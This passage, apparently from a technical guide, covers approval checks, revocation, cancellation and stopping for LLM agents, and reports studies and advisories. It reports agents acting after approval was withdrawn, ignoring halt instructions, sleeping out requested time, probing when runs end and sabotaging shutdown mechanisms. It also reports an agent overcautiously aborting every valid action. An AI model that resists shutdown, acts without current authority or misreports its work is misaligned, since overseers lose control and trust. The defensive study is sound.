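*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) traces fencing tokens to Chubby, a lock service that Burrows described in 2006, and recommends the same check for coding agents whose work a scheduler has reassigned. A version check would also refuse A's write to a single record, but a fencing token can cover several records at once, and actions such as starting a deployment, where there may be no version to compare.

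The harness can make expiry less common by renewing the lease while the model is working. A longer lease also helps, but it makes everyone wait longer after a crash. *Token Coherence* (2026) describes a system with a default lease of 30 seconds and reports that a valid write could be undone because the model had not finished generating in time. An agent's own forecast is a poor guide to the right length, given the errors that AgentTime measured. The harness should also release the lock, because when Cursor let coding agents coordinate through a shared file, some held their locks too long or failed to release them.

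A fencing token protects only services that check it, and most email services do not. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) stresses that a new token is no evidence that the previous holder's action never happened. Agent B still has to find out what Agent A completed before repeating any of A's work.

### Enforcing order and deadlines

Many rules about time concern only the order of steps. For example, an agent may be required to identify a customer before opening an order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces such rules. A developer writes the rules in a small formal language. Before each tool call, a solver checks whether the call would break a rule, given the earlier calls. If it would, the system blocks the call and has the model generate another.

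On customer service tasks for a shop and an airline, compliance rose from 77.4% to 100% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% with GPT-5. The agents also completed slightly more tasks within the rules, 75.2% instead of 71.8% for Claude. Compliance reached 100% largely because the system blocks every call that breaks a written rule. It does not help if the developer forgot a rule or wrote one incorrectly.

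These rules cover the order of events, not the time of day, so a deadline needs a separate check against one trusted clock, with a margin for that clock's error. For example, if an agent announces that it will delete old files at 17:00 unless someone objects, and the trusted clock may be up to ten minutes off, the deletion tool should block the deletion until the clock shows 17:10. An agent that has to file an objection by 17:00 should do so before the same clock shows 16:50.

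### When a timing error concerns alignment

Many timing errors only waste effort. If an agent looks up an unchanged regulation again, or two agents do the same harmless research because a lease expired, it costs the principal a little money.

A deadline for objection is more serious, because it limits the agent's authority. If the agent deletes the files at 16:50, a colleague who objects at 16:55 is within the deadline but too late to save them. If a clock tool returned the wrong time, this is an ordinary bug with a severe result. The failure is relevant to alignment if the agent never checked the time, or if it noted in its reasoning that the deadline had not passed and went ahead anyway. It is also relevant to alignment if an agent files its principal's objection a day late and reports it as filed on time. The principal may lose the right to object and will not know to ask for an extension.

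A log that puts an approval and a payment in the wrong order is usually an ordinary bug too, since the agent did not set the clocks. But it can mislead whoever investigates the agent. In the example above, a legitimate payment looks unauthorised. If the reviewer's clock had been slow instead, an agent that paid before getting approval could have looked compliant. Investigators should confirm the order from recorded dependencies before they judge the agent's conduct.

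Waiting until the requested time is up is harder to classify. Of the 158 Astra runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify, 14 had the agent explicitly sleep after it appeared to have finished. They do not treat this as evidence that the agent was evading oversight, and a user who asked for an hour's work may lose little, since asking for longer work left the score unchanged on nearly two thirds of tasks. But if the agent sleeps for fifty minutes and then reports an hour of work, the report is false. They also warn that control over time has a second use, citing an investigation of agents that had probed when their runs would end. Those agents are believed to come from internal OpenAI runs.

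## Checking that approval still holds when the action takes effect

An agent's authority can end before any deadline, because the person who approved an action can withdraw approval while the agent is still preparing to act. Suppose a manager approves the release of build 12, a new version of a company's website.

| Time | Event | Build 12 | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The manager approves the release | Unchanged | Valid |
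| 10:01 | The agent reads the approval and starts some final tests | Unchanged | Valid |
| 10:03 | The manager withdraws the approval | Unchanged | Withdrawn |
| 10:05 | The agent requests the release, and the release service publishes the build | Unchanged | Withdrawn |

The release service may well check that the build hasn't changed since the agent read it. That check passes, because withdrawing the approval changed a record in the approval service, not the build. Santos-Grueiro (2026) points out in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* that the task then looks like a success.

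An agent's action can also fall outside an approval when nothing has changed since the approval was given. If a manager approves an update to ticket 42 and the agent updates ticket 99 instead, nobody approved the update to ticket 99, even though the approval is still valid and neither ticket had changed since the manager last saw it.

Permission systems had related problems before AI agents existed. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues) describes the system that controls who may open a file in Google's services. In one of the paper's examples, quoted by the company AuthZed, Alice removes Bob from a document's access list and then asks Charlie to add new text. If the system checks Bob's access against the old list, he can read the new text.

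Agents widen the gap by separating approval from the power to act. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) notes that the person who approved a code change on GitHub used to hold the credential that merged it. Now the agent may hold the credential while a human reviews the change elsewhere, so the merge can go ahead without the human. A log entry that reads "Alice approved" doesn't close this gap, because it doesn't identify which version of the code she approved or under which policy.

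### Five conditions at the commit point

The commit point is the last moment when a service can withhold an action. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service check authority at that point, and calls this commit-time authorization. The action needs a justification that meets up to five conditions.

| Condition | For the release of build 12 |
|---|---|
| The grant is live | The manager approved the release and has not withdrawn the approval |
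| The premises are current | The facts behind the approval still hold, such as the version of the site that the build will replace |
| The dependencies are finished | The security scan has completed |
| The request matches the exact effect | The build, the target and the operation are the ones the manager approved |
| The path is still open | Nobody has cancelled the workflow in which the agent is acting |

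Every policy must require the live grant and the exact match. The other three requirements apply where the developer has declared them. The check then runs as follows.

1. The agent proposes the action. It can point to an approval, but it cannot write or alter the evidence.
2. A trusted adapter collects a signed claim for each condition from the service that keeps the relevant record.
3. A monitor called CommitGate looks for one justification that meets all the conditions, and refuses the action if it finds none.
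4. The service that carries out the action checks again, in the same indivisible step as the write.

The fourth step matters because the manager may withdraw the approval just after the third step. If one lock covers both the check and the write, the withdrawal comes either before the check, which then fails, or after the write, when it is too late to stop the write. If one manager withdraws approval, the release can still proceed as long as it has a valid approval from another manager.

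Shu (2026) used a similar design in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* to measure how much the timing of the check matters. After each action passed its first check, a program changed the situation, which left 4,403 actions invalid and 5,899 still valid. Relying on the first check let all the invalid actions through. Checking only the action again at the commit point let 61% of them through, and checking only the authorization let 39% through. Checking both together stopped every invalid action and blocked none of the valid ones.

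None of this works if the agent can bypass the service. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore give the credential only to the component that checks the approval. They observe that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically give the commands they run access to the user's own credentials.

### A permission that nobody gave

Checking every condition is not enough if the evidence comes from different approvals. In Santos-Grueiro's example, an approver gives approval 3, which allows an agent to change the status of a ticket at version 7. Someone then edits the ticket, making it version 8. The approver gives approval 4 for the new version and later revokes it, but approval 3 stays on file.

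| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 | The two combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the approval live? | Yes | No, revoked | Yes, from approval 3 |
| Was it given for the current version, 8? | No, for version 7 | Yes | Yes, from approval 4 |
| Correct decision | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Decision if the service checks each condition separately | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |

Every claim in the last column is authentic and current, but the approver considered version 8 only once and revoked that approval. A harness can combine the two approvals by accident if it checks separately whether the ticket has a live approval and whether the version number is current.

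The remedy is to put the identifier of a single justification in every signed claim and reject any set of claims whose identifiers differ. Santos-Grueiro built the case in LangChain, a common agent framework. The identifier check blocked the write, which went through when the check was removed. All known cases of combined approvals are constructed, so it is unclear how often they happen in practice.

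Santos-Grueiro also proved the main guarantees in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. In the model, whenever the service accepts a justification for a ticket, a live approval exists that someone gave for the ticket's current version. The proof assumes that:

- the services issue honest claims and never reuse an identifier,
- the policy requires a claim about the version,
- every write passes through the service that checks, and
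- the check and the write are indivisible.

Counterexamples in the same model show why these assumptions matter. For instance, a service that acts on an earlier check can write after a revocation, and a policy that omits a relevant fact permits forbidden actions no matter how carefully the service applies it. The proofs cover the model, not the Python code that implements it.

### Mismatched and outdated approvals in products

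Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories, all with fixes, from the agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. In twelve, nothing changed between the approval and the action, but the product did something the approval had not covered. In the other five, the product still relied on the approval after a change that should have invalidated it.

GitLab's *OpenClaw's system.run approvals did not bind mutable script operands* (2026) describes one of the five. After a person approved a command that ran a script, the script could change before the command ran. OpenClaw would still run the changed script because the command's text matched what the person had approved. GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026) describes one of the twelve. A stray space in a program's name could make a different program run from the one the approver saw. The collection shows that these failures occur in real products,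 but it doesn't show how often, because 13 of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw and several related kinds of flaw are excluded.

Popular frameworks also skip this check. According to Santos-Grueiro, neither LangChain's approval feature nor the OpenHands coding agent rereads the approval or any outside facts when an approved call runs. In a paired test with five models, LangChain carried out all 28 writes whose authority had lapsed while they waited for approval, and the protected version refused all 28. The models had no turn between the lapse and the write, so a more careful model would not have stopped the writes.

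*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour in another framework, Agno. A person approved a bank transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account, and another payment then used up the reserve. The transfer still ran in all four test cases with each of three models. In four further cases per model, the person withdrew one transfer and approved another, but the first transfer still ran.

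They also replayed 59 public workflows from the automation platform n8n, and four of them carried out the protected action after the reviewer chose Reject. Three never checked the reviewer's answer, and the fourth recorded the status as "Approved" in its rejection branch. The models did much better than the software around them. In 300 runs in which a person rejected an action in a shop's customer service system, no model carried it out.

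### What agents do when their authority changes

Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents notice when an approval no longer holds. Five models worked on 18 tasks that each ended in a lasting change to a record, and their instructions allowed the change only while the approval and its conditions still held. In every run, a relevant fact was changed by its owner after the agent had started to prepare. Depending on the run, the agent received no signal, received a notice along with the result of its preparation, or had a tool for checking the status. The service itself did not check authority.

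The table shows how many of the 36 runs in each condition completed the task without authority. The provider of Claude Fable 5 refused some requests, so that model's figures cover only the runs that were answered.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
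| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

The first column overstates how careless the agents were. In 22 of the 36 runs, the owner withdrew the approval or closed the path, and the agent's ordinary tools could not detect this. In the other 14, the agent could have found the change by rereading the record. GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead without authority in 8 of those 14 runs and Sonnet in 9, so neither routinely reread the record.

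A notice worked well for the three stronger models. Most of Qwen's failures occurred because it sent the write together with the preparation, before any notice could arrive. The status tool helped only GPT-5.6 Sol, which queried it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet did so in 12. A developer who gives an agent a way to check its approval should therefore have the harness run the check and show the model the result.

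An explicit warning can also make agents too cautious. In a separate study of 54 invented tasks, the models saw the result of a validity check and had to commit or abort, with no chance to ask again. GPT-5.6 Sol committed 4 of 215 actions marked as invalid, but it also aborted all 54 valid ones, saying a new check was needed. Qwen committed 207 of the 215 invalid actions.

Standard benchmarks can give full credit to agents that act after approval has been withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro took three tasks from τ-bench and withdrew the customer's approval just before the agent's first change. Each model ran each task once. Four of the five models made the unauthorised change in every run, and the official scorer gave all twelve runs full credit because it checks only the final state of the database. A company that trained or chose agents by that score would reward them for acting without authority.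 When the agents learned of the withdrawal from a status query, none of them made the change.

### Carrying an approval from one service to another

An indivisible check is straightforward when one database holds both the approval and the ticket, but often they are held in two services and no lock covers both. Santos-Grueiro compared several ways to handle this, running each combination 15 times. All 15 runs of a given combination had the same outcome.

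| Protection | Approval withdrawn before the last check | Approval withdrawn after it |
|---|---|---|
| Version check on the ticket | Unauthorised write | Unauthorised write |
| Rereading both services just before the write | Refused | Unauthorised write |
| Single-use reservation | Refused | Refused |

A reservation is a short-lived permit that carries authority from the approval service to the ticket service.

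1. The approval service confirms that the approval is still live. It then signs a permit that names the exact action, the ticket's version, an expiry time and a number that works only once.
2. The ticket service checks the signature, the version, the expiry time and whether anyone has used the number before.
3. It records the number as used in the same transaction as the write.

In all the runs in the table, the manager withdrew approval before the approval service issued the permit. Withdrawing approval later does not cancel the permit, which stays usable until it expires. If the permit has a lifetime T and each service's clock is within e of the true time, the ticket can still change up to T + 2e after the permit is issued. The approval service's clock may be fast by e, which makes the expiry time e too late, and the ticket service's clock may be slow by e, which delays its refusal by another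 e. With a ten-second permit and clocks within one second of the true time, a manager who withdraws approval immediately after the permit is issued could see the ticket change up to twelve seconds later.

A shorter permit lifetime reduces this risk, but more permits expire unused. In one test, sixteen workers shared a client program and a permit typically took 342 milliseconds to reach the ticket service, so permits that lasted 100 milliseconds almost always expired first. When each worker had its own program, about 96% of the writes arrived before their permits expired. A developer should measure this delay and set the lifetime a little above it. If an owner needs a withdrawal of approval to take effect immediately, the approval service must be able to cancel permits, or both services must take part in the commit.

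Other designs set different cutoffs for when a revocation can still block an action. *CONTINUITY* (2026) proposes checking for revocation again at the final step, even if the permit is still valid. In *AID-Guard* (2026), a revocation blocks requests the system has not yet submitted but does not recall those it has. Recalling work under way is the separate problem of stopping an agent.

Approving an action does not reserve the resources it will use. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, give the example of a team that has spent 9 credits of its daily limit of 10. Two agents each check a transfer of 1 credit, each from a different account. Both checks pass and both transfers run, so the team has spent 11 credits.

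Checking the budget again at the commit point prevents this, but a person can end up approving an action that then fails the check. In Peng and Wu's test, other agents spent the money while a person was considering a transfer, and every transfer awaiting approval failed its second check. Reserving the money when the request went to the person prevented all of these failures, but it meant refusing other agents in the meantime. Existing governance tools also allowed actions on outdated authority in a simulated purchasing workflow. The authority was out of date for about 13 of the 72 workflows that went through under Microsoft's toolkit, and for 41 of the 108 under a tool called Omnigent.

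### What the check refuses and what it misses

CommitGate added an average delay of less than a millisecond to a path of about 50 milliseconds. Needless refusals are a bigger problem than this delay. When Santos-Grueiro tied each approval to the version of the whole ticket, a change to a field the agent had never read blocked several writes. All five models also grouped two approved writes in one message, and the first write invalidated the second by changing the version. Narrower conditions can avoid such refusals. In one set of tests, counters that covered a whole service blocked all nine harmless cases, while conditions limited to the facts behind each action blocked none.

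A refusal disrupts an agent's work less if the agent has another authorised way to proceed. In a test with OpenHands, agents fixed a bug and published the result. Their instructions named a command for checking the approval and a staging site they could use if they lost permission for the live one. No agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable or Sonnet used the command before first trying to publish. Without a separate check on the approval, all 12 of these agents' releases went live after permission was withdrawn. With the check, none did, and in 11 of 12 runs the agent published to staging instead.

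Tests should also count approved actions that never run, because otherwise a system that blocks every action would get a perfect safety score. Deng and colleagues found that the framework CrewAI ran none of the rejected actions, but after a pause it also failed to run 336 of 672 approved ones. It had saved the approvals but no longer had the steps in its schedule.

The most serious weakness of these checks is that every relevant fact must be listed in advance. Shu's check let through 25% of a wider set of simulated attacks because its conditions did not cover everything the attacks changed. Shu's reimplementation of commit-time authorization let through 44.5%. Santos-Grueiro replies that the reimplementation used a different policy and a different final service, but this also shows how much the protection depends on the policy.

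A command can have effects that nobody approved even when it exactly matches the approved one. In *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026), a person's approval covered one exact command to save changes to a code repository. The repository ran its own script before each save, and in 9 of 20 runs the script added a file that nobody had approved. Comparing the command's text could not catch this because the text had not changed. The person should approve the resulting set of files, and the tool should check that the set still matches just before it saves.

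Even when an approval matches the action exactly and is still current, the person who gave it may not have understood the request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports a study in which people approved 55% of unsafe requests when they saw an ordinary prompt, 33% when they also saw a log of earlier steps, and 24% when the prompt set out the consequences. The difference between 33% and 24% is small enough to be chance, so most of the benefit seems to come from the extra information rather than its format. Approvals of legitimate requests also fell, from 92% to 86%.

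### When the approval service does not answer

If the approval service is down, the system can refuse the action (fail closed) or allow it (fail open). Microsoft's *ADR 0013* (2026) records a decision to fail closed whenever a policy check ends in an error or a timeout. Failing open is simpler and avoids needless refusals, but anyone who can cause errors, for instance by overloading the service, could get around every rule.

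Developers may unknowingly build approval checks that fail open, meaning the agent proceeds when the check cannot run. Claude Code can call a company's own web service at set points in its work, and developers may find this a convenient place to check for approval. According to the unofficial Claude Code Guide's *HTTP Hooks*, Claude Code carries on if that call times out or cannot connect. A team that relies on such a call can test this by switching off its approval service and seeing what the agent does.

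Refusing is the right default for payments, deletions, messages and releases, since a late release usually does less harm than one that somebody had cancelled. Proceeding is justified in two situations:

- The service already holds an unexpired permit for this exact action. The approval service confirmed the approval moments ago, and the principal accepted the permit's lifetime as a risk.
- Waiting could do more harm than acting, and the principal has given a separate approval for use during outages. For example, an agent may have permission to shut down an overheating server when it cannot reach anyone, but not to erase its disks.

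The outage approval is a permission still in force, with its own conditions, so an agent that uses it is not bypassing the check. The service needs a local copy of the approval, which should have an expiry date. If there is no outage approval, the agent should not assume that its principal would have agreed because the task is urgent.

The error message should show whether the manager withdrew the approval or the approval service did not answer. A withdrawal is a restriction, so the agent should escalate, whereas a missing answer is a fault, so the agent can wait and retry.

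### Who is responsible for the unauthorised action

Under the four questions, the release of build 12 lacked current authorization, regardless of what the agent knew. The company can restore the old version, but customers may already have seen the new one. If the agent reports the release as approved, it misleads the manager. Whether the incident is relevant to alignment depends on what the agent chose to do.

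If the agent had no way to learn that approval had been withdrawn, any model would have done the same, and the fault is in the release service, which did not check that the approval still held. The same applies to LangChain's delayed writes and to the n8n workflows that ignored a rejection. If the agent received notice of the withdrawal and published anyway, its choice contributed directly to the failure.

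The agent that had a status tool but did not use it is harder to judge. Under the same instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always checked and Sonnet usually did not, so a different model would often have changed the result. That makes the incident relevant to alignment under the test. On Christiano's narrow definition, it may still be a mistake by an agent that was trying to help and assumed that approvals last. An accurate report from the agent, such as "approved at 10:01, not checked again before release", would at least give the manager a reason to look into it.

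When approvals have been combined, a reviewer should find out who put the evidence together. If the harness did, the problem is an ordinary bug. It would be more than an ordinary bug if an agent had been refused twice and then searched the records for claims that would pass together, because the agent would be treating the approver's decision as an obstacle.

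## Stopping an agent that has actions under way

Withdrawing an approval can block an action that a service has not yet accepted, but it does not stop one already under way. Suppose an agent is refunding 300 customers after a billing error, and a manager notices that the refunds are twice the right amount and presses Stop. By then the agent has finished 120 refunds, and other work is at various stages.

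| Work under way at 14:02 | What happens if the harness simply exits |
|---|---|
| Three refund requests are on their way to the payment service | The service carries them out |
| A sub-agent on another machine has just received a list of 40 customers | It issues refunds until someone stops it too |
| A tool server is waiting to retry a refund that timed out | The retry goes out 30 seconds later |
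| A queue holds 60 emails announcing the refunds | The email service keeps sending them |
| A scheduler will start a job at midnight to refund the remaining customers | The job runs |

An agent is hard to stop for the same reasons as any distributed system. Nobody can recall a request once it has been sent, the stop signal reaches workers at different times, and a queue or timer can start work again after every worker has stopped. A restart can also undo the stop. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, warns that a marker meant for crashed runs can remain after a deliberate stop, so the restarted harness continues work the user had ended.

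The manager needs to know whether the stop signal arrived everywhere, whether the agent complied, and whether the refunds have stopped. The answers can differ, since an agent may comply at once while three refunds still go through, and an agent that ignores the signal can do no more damage if the payment service has blocked its account. Joshi interrupted a 30-second command in his own harness. The harness immediately recorded the command as "aborted before completion", but in all three runs the command kept running and completed its side effect.

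### Where a stop can act

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, compares stopping an agent with stopping older machines. An escalator has one button, and pressing it is usually safe. Operators shut down a chemical plant in a set order, because stopping it abruptly can cause the release they want to prevent. Halting one train affects the trains behind it, so drivers and controllers have to coordinate. Stopping an agent can involve all of these difficulties. Its developer, the company using it and the operators of its infrastructure each control a part, and halting one part may leave the others running.

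Perez points out that revoking a credential or cutting a connection works regardless of what the model writes, because only the program around the model can act. The table applies this to the four places where a stop can take effect.

| Place | What a stop does there | What it can leave running |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Puts an instruction to stop in its context | Everything, if the model does not comply, and otherwise any calls already made |
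| Harness | Ends the loop, so that no new model requests or tool calls start | Requests already sent, background commands and sub-agents elsewhere |
| Tool interface | Refuses new calls from the stopped run | Calls it has already passed on, and tools that bypass it |
| Service | Blocks the agent's account and cancels pending requests where it can | Work at other services |

Stopping actions at the service depends least on the agent's cooperation, but it covers only that service. The manager in the example would need to act at the payment service, the email service and the scheduler, as well as in both harnesses.

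Perez distinguishes hard stops, which revoke a system's identity and authorisations, from soft stops, which reduce its permissions. A soft stop is often more useful at first, because an agent that loses permission to pay but can still read the ledger can help establish which refunds went through.

Real systems often have no working stop. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means for it, while cases of informational or economic harm mostly lacked someone with clear authority to stop the system. Reported incidents are not a random sample, so the 80% is not a rate for AI systems in general.

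### What MCP and A2A promise about cancellation

Under the current specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a client should cancel any request that times out, so cancellation routinely happens without anyone pressing Stop. Over the web, the client can cancel a request by closing the connection. If the tool server is on the same machine, the client must send it a notification with the request's number.

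Under the Model Context Protocol's cancellation rules, a server that receives a cancellation should stop processing, free its resources and send no response. It may ignore the cancellation if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished or cannot cancel the work, so cancelling a request does not guarantee that the work stops. The client should ignore any response that arrives after it cancels.

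The client may be unable to tell whether the server stopped in time or completed the refund, since the server doesn't have to reply in either case. If a late response arrives, it may be the only evidence that the refund happened. The harness can withhold the response from the model, as the rules are meant to ensure, but should log it for whoever has to work out what happened.

Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an extension in which the server can answer a call for a long job with a handle. The client can use the handle to request cancellation and to check the job's status, including after that request. However, the server decides for each call whether to issue a handle, and the July 2026 release moved this feature out of the core protocol, so a harness cannot count on getting one.

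Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for handing tasks to other agents. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, an earlier definition of the service, states that after a cancellation, "if supported", the caller should expect no more updates about the task. The newer *Package lf.a2a.v1*, also from Google Cloud, describes an operation that cancels a task in progress and returns the task to the caller. Each task has a state and a history, according to a guide by the Agentic AI Foundation, so the caller may learn how far the work got.

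When an agent stops sending updates, its actions may still be taking effect. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents work together without revealing their plans or tools, so a caller that cancels a task cannot see which payments the other agent had under way and has to rely on that agent's report.

*CancelTask*, part of the defence company Anduril's task manager, offers a clearer arrangement. The task manager immediately cancels any task it has not yet sent to an agent. Otherwise it forwards the cancellation to the agent, which must either mark the task as ended or reject the cancellation and give a reason. The caller can therefore distinguish a refused cancellation from one that is still awaiting an answer.

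### Frameworks that let actions through after a stop

Most agent frameworks let developers pause a run for approval, cancel it or limit its time. Developers naturally assume that while a stop is in force, no action it should block will take effect. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested this assumption on six frameworks: LangGraph in its Python and JavaScript versions, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The frameworks' documentation implies that the assumption holds but does not formally guarantee it.

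The tests used no language model. Each was a small workflow of ordinary functions that wrote a log entry when a real action would have become irrevocable. Khan decided in advance what counted as a violation, so each test had a yes-or-no result that depended only on the framework. The results were the same in at least three separate computing environments.

| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing takes effect while a person is deciding | Failed in all five frameworks that ask before acting |
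| Resuming a run does not repeat finished actions | Failed in two of the five tested, both versions of LangGraph |
| Nothing takes effect after a cancellation | Failed in all six, though in three of them only with some kinds of tool |
| Nothing takes effect after a timeout | Failed in three, while in CrewAI the timeout error appeared only after the action had finished |

CrewAI is missing from the first row because it asks for a person's review only after a tool has run.

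These failures are timing bugs. In the first row, the pause holds back one action while others in the same step go ahead, so a person who then clicks Reject may be too late. In the cancellation tests, the stop reached the code that was waiting for a tool but did not always reach the tool itself. Whether it did could depend on how the developer had written the tool, and a status of "cancelled" does not show whether the tool stopped. The OpenAI framework avoids one version of the problem by not allowing a time limit on a tool that it cannot interrupt.

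Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a system that records a workflow's progress so that it can resume after a crash. Temporal did not repeat finished actions, but its pauses and cancellations had gaps too. A tool that sent regular heartbeats received the cancellation and took no action, but the same tool without heartbeats completed its action after the run already appeared cancelled to the caller. Developers therefore have to make slow tools check for cancellation while running.

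Khan tested whether the pause bug affects real agents by running four models in LangGraph on three tasks chosen to expose it. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The rate ranged from 44% with GPT-4o to zero with a DeepSeek model. On customer service tasks from an independent benchmark, models mostly made one change at a time, so the bug rarely had a chance to appear. A company that has never seen the bug may be avoiding it only because of how its current model behaves, and could encounter it after switching models.

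Khan's repair is SoundGate, a separate program that every action must pass before it takes effect. It applies four rules:

- Hold an action that needs approval until someone decides.
- Refuse an action that someone has rejected.
- Refuse a repeat of an action that has already passed.
- Refuse everything from a cancelled run, however late it arrives.

With SoundGate in place, no action went through during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs, and the gate also blocked the other violations Khan had measured. It added about a millisecond per write.

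If a framework runs several actions at once and a pause holds back only one of them, the framework can make the others wait their turn, let them through, or check each one against the pause just before it takes effect. A framework could include that check itself, but a gate outside the framework protects a company without waiting for every framework to be fixed.

SoundGate covers only actions that go through it. Khan showed that operating system rules can force a tool's network traffic through the gate by letting the tool connect to nothing else. The gate also can't stop actions it has already released. In the refund example, it would refuse the sub-agent's 40 refunds, but the three requests already on their way would still reach the payment service.

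### Models that read a halt and carry on

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested whether agents obey an instruction to stop mid-task. The agents had to check a server's disk space, memory and load, which took several read-only commands. After the first or second command, a notice told the agent to issue no further commands and report what it had done. The notice appeared in the command's output or as a message in the conversation. A run counted as stopped only if the agent issued no more commands.

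| Model | Where the halt appeared | Agent mentioned it | Agent stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Conversation | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o mini, repeat test | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Command output | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

In the first two rows, agents ran about 2.5 more commands after the halt, nearly all that remained of the task. When the halt appeared in the conversation, they typically finished the check and then mentioned that someone had asked them to stop.

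An agent may be right to ignore a halt instruction in command output, because attackers can plant instructions there. Munirathinam accepts that a malicious server could send the same notice. Perez describes an agent that obeyed a stranger who had copied its owner's display name. It shut itself down, deleted its files and gave the stranger its administrator rights. A stop instruction should come through a channel that lets the harness confirm who sent it.

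That explanation is weaker for the halt messages in the conversation, which the agents had clearly read. But these are old models, and finishing the check was harmless, so the experiment does not show what a current model would do halfway through a batch of wrong refunds.

Agents were more likely to comply before they had started a task. When a server's login notice barred automated access, four models withdrew in a combined 66 of 80 runs. GPT-4o withdrew in 15 of its 20 runs, but it never stopped after it had begun a task. Munirathinam suggests that the drive to complete a task competes with the request to stop.

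Perez cites a more extreme result from Schlatter and colleagues, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so that they could finish their work, even after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown. In more realistic, harmless scenarios, models resisted about 16% of the time. Perez concludes that stopping an agent has to depend on controls that the agent cannot alter or get around.

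Munirathinam tested one such control, a harness that ended the loop as soon as the halt appeared in a tool result. Across six models on a simulated task, the harness stopped all 120 runs, whereas the agents stopped by themselves in only 28 of 120, and 20 of those 28 were Gemini runs. The design guarantees the harness's perfect score, as Munirathinam acknowledges, but the harness also stopped none of the 60 runs that had no halt. Outside an experiment, anyone who can write text into a tool result could stop the agent this way, so the signal should go directly to the harness.

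### When the user changes the request

Users often want to change a task rather than end it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 165 web tasks, such as shopping or planning a route. A simulated user interrupted the agent 60% of the way through its original course of action to add a requirement, correct a mistake or drop a detail.

Claude Opus 4.5 did best, meeting the final request in 55% of tasks after an addition and 54% after a correction. Mistral Large 3 met it in about 22% of tasks after an addition. When Opus never received the message, its scores were 13% and 2% respectively, so it did use the new information. These comparison runs do not show how much the interruption itself hurt, because no agent received the complete request at the start. Agents may have failed some tasks because the tasks were hard.

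In one failed run, an agent was comparing walking and driving times when the user gave a new starting point. The agent acknowledged the change and may have intended to comply, but it left the old starting point in the web form and so reported times for the wrong route.

The same error is more serious with requests in flight. If the manager corrects a refund while the original request is on its way, the agent has to change its plan and also settle the first request before it sends the corrected one. The harness also affects how soon the agent learns of the change. Joshi notes that some harnesses hold a user's message until the current turn ends, while others add it at the next step.

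### Matching the remedy to the fault

If a framework lets actions through after a stop, developers need to change its code or put a gate around it. Training a more obedient model would not help, since Khan found these failures with no model involved. Under the four questions, this is an ordinary bug, though its effect may be unauthorised and irreversible.

If a model reads a valid stop and then starts another action, it chooses to contribute to the unauthorised effect, which makes the incident relevant to alignment. A harness can contain the damage by ending the loop, but only in its own system, so developers also need to train models to obey legitimate stops and test whether they do.

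A reviewer can separate the two faults by comparing when the stop reached the model, when the model requested the action, and when the action went out. If the model requested the action after reading the stop, the model failed to stop. If the model requested it before reading the stop, but it went out after the harness had accepted the stop, the harness or framework failed to block it. If the action went out before the stop, it was already in flight and neither fault occurred.

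Inaccurate messages from the harness can also lead the model to give a false account. If the harness reports that a command was aborted when it had finished, the model may repeat the error. Joshi's harness sometimes described an action to the model as "denied" when a stop had only closed the approval request. Separate messages for "did not run", "did not finish" and "outcome unknown" would give the model an accurate basis for its report.

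### A procedure for stopping

1. **Refuse new actions.** Mark the run as stopped at the tool interface and at each service that allows it. Switch off its retry timers, queues and scheduled jobs, and close open approval requests so that a late click on Allow cannot start anything. Leave read access in place.
2. **Drain or cancel the work under way.** Draining means letting an action finish. This is better when an interruption would do more harm, for instance halfway through moving a customer's records. Cancel the rest, and contact every sub-agent until it confirms that it has stopped. The principal should specify in advance which actions may finish, because an agent that chooses for itself could treat the whole task as unfinished business.
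3. **List the unknown outcomes.** Include every request without a confirmed result, even if the harness cancelled it. Check each one against the service's records, allowing time for late commits.
4. **Report.** Tell the principal what finished, what never started and what remains unknown. The principal can then decide whether to compensate for finished actions and whether the run may resume.

The order matters because a retry timer can send a new request while the harness is still cancelling old ones, which would leave the list of unknown outcomes incomplete.

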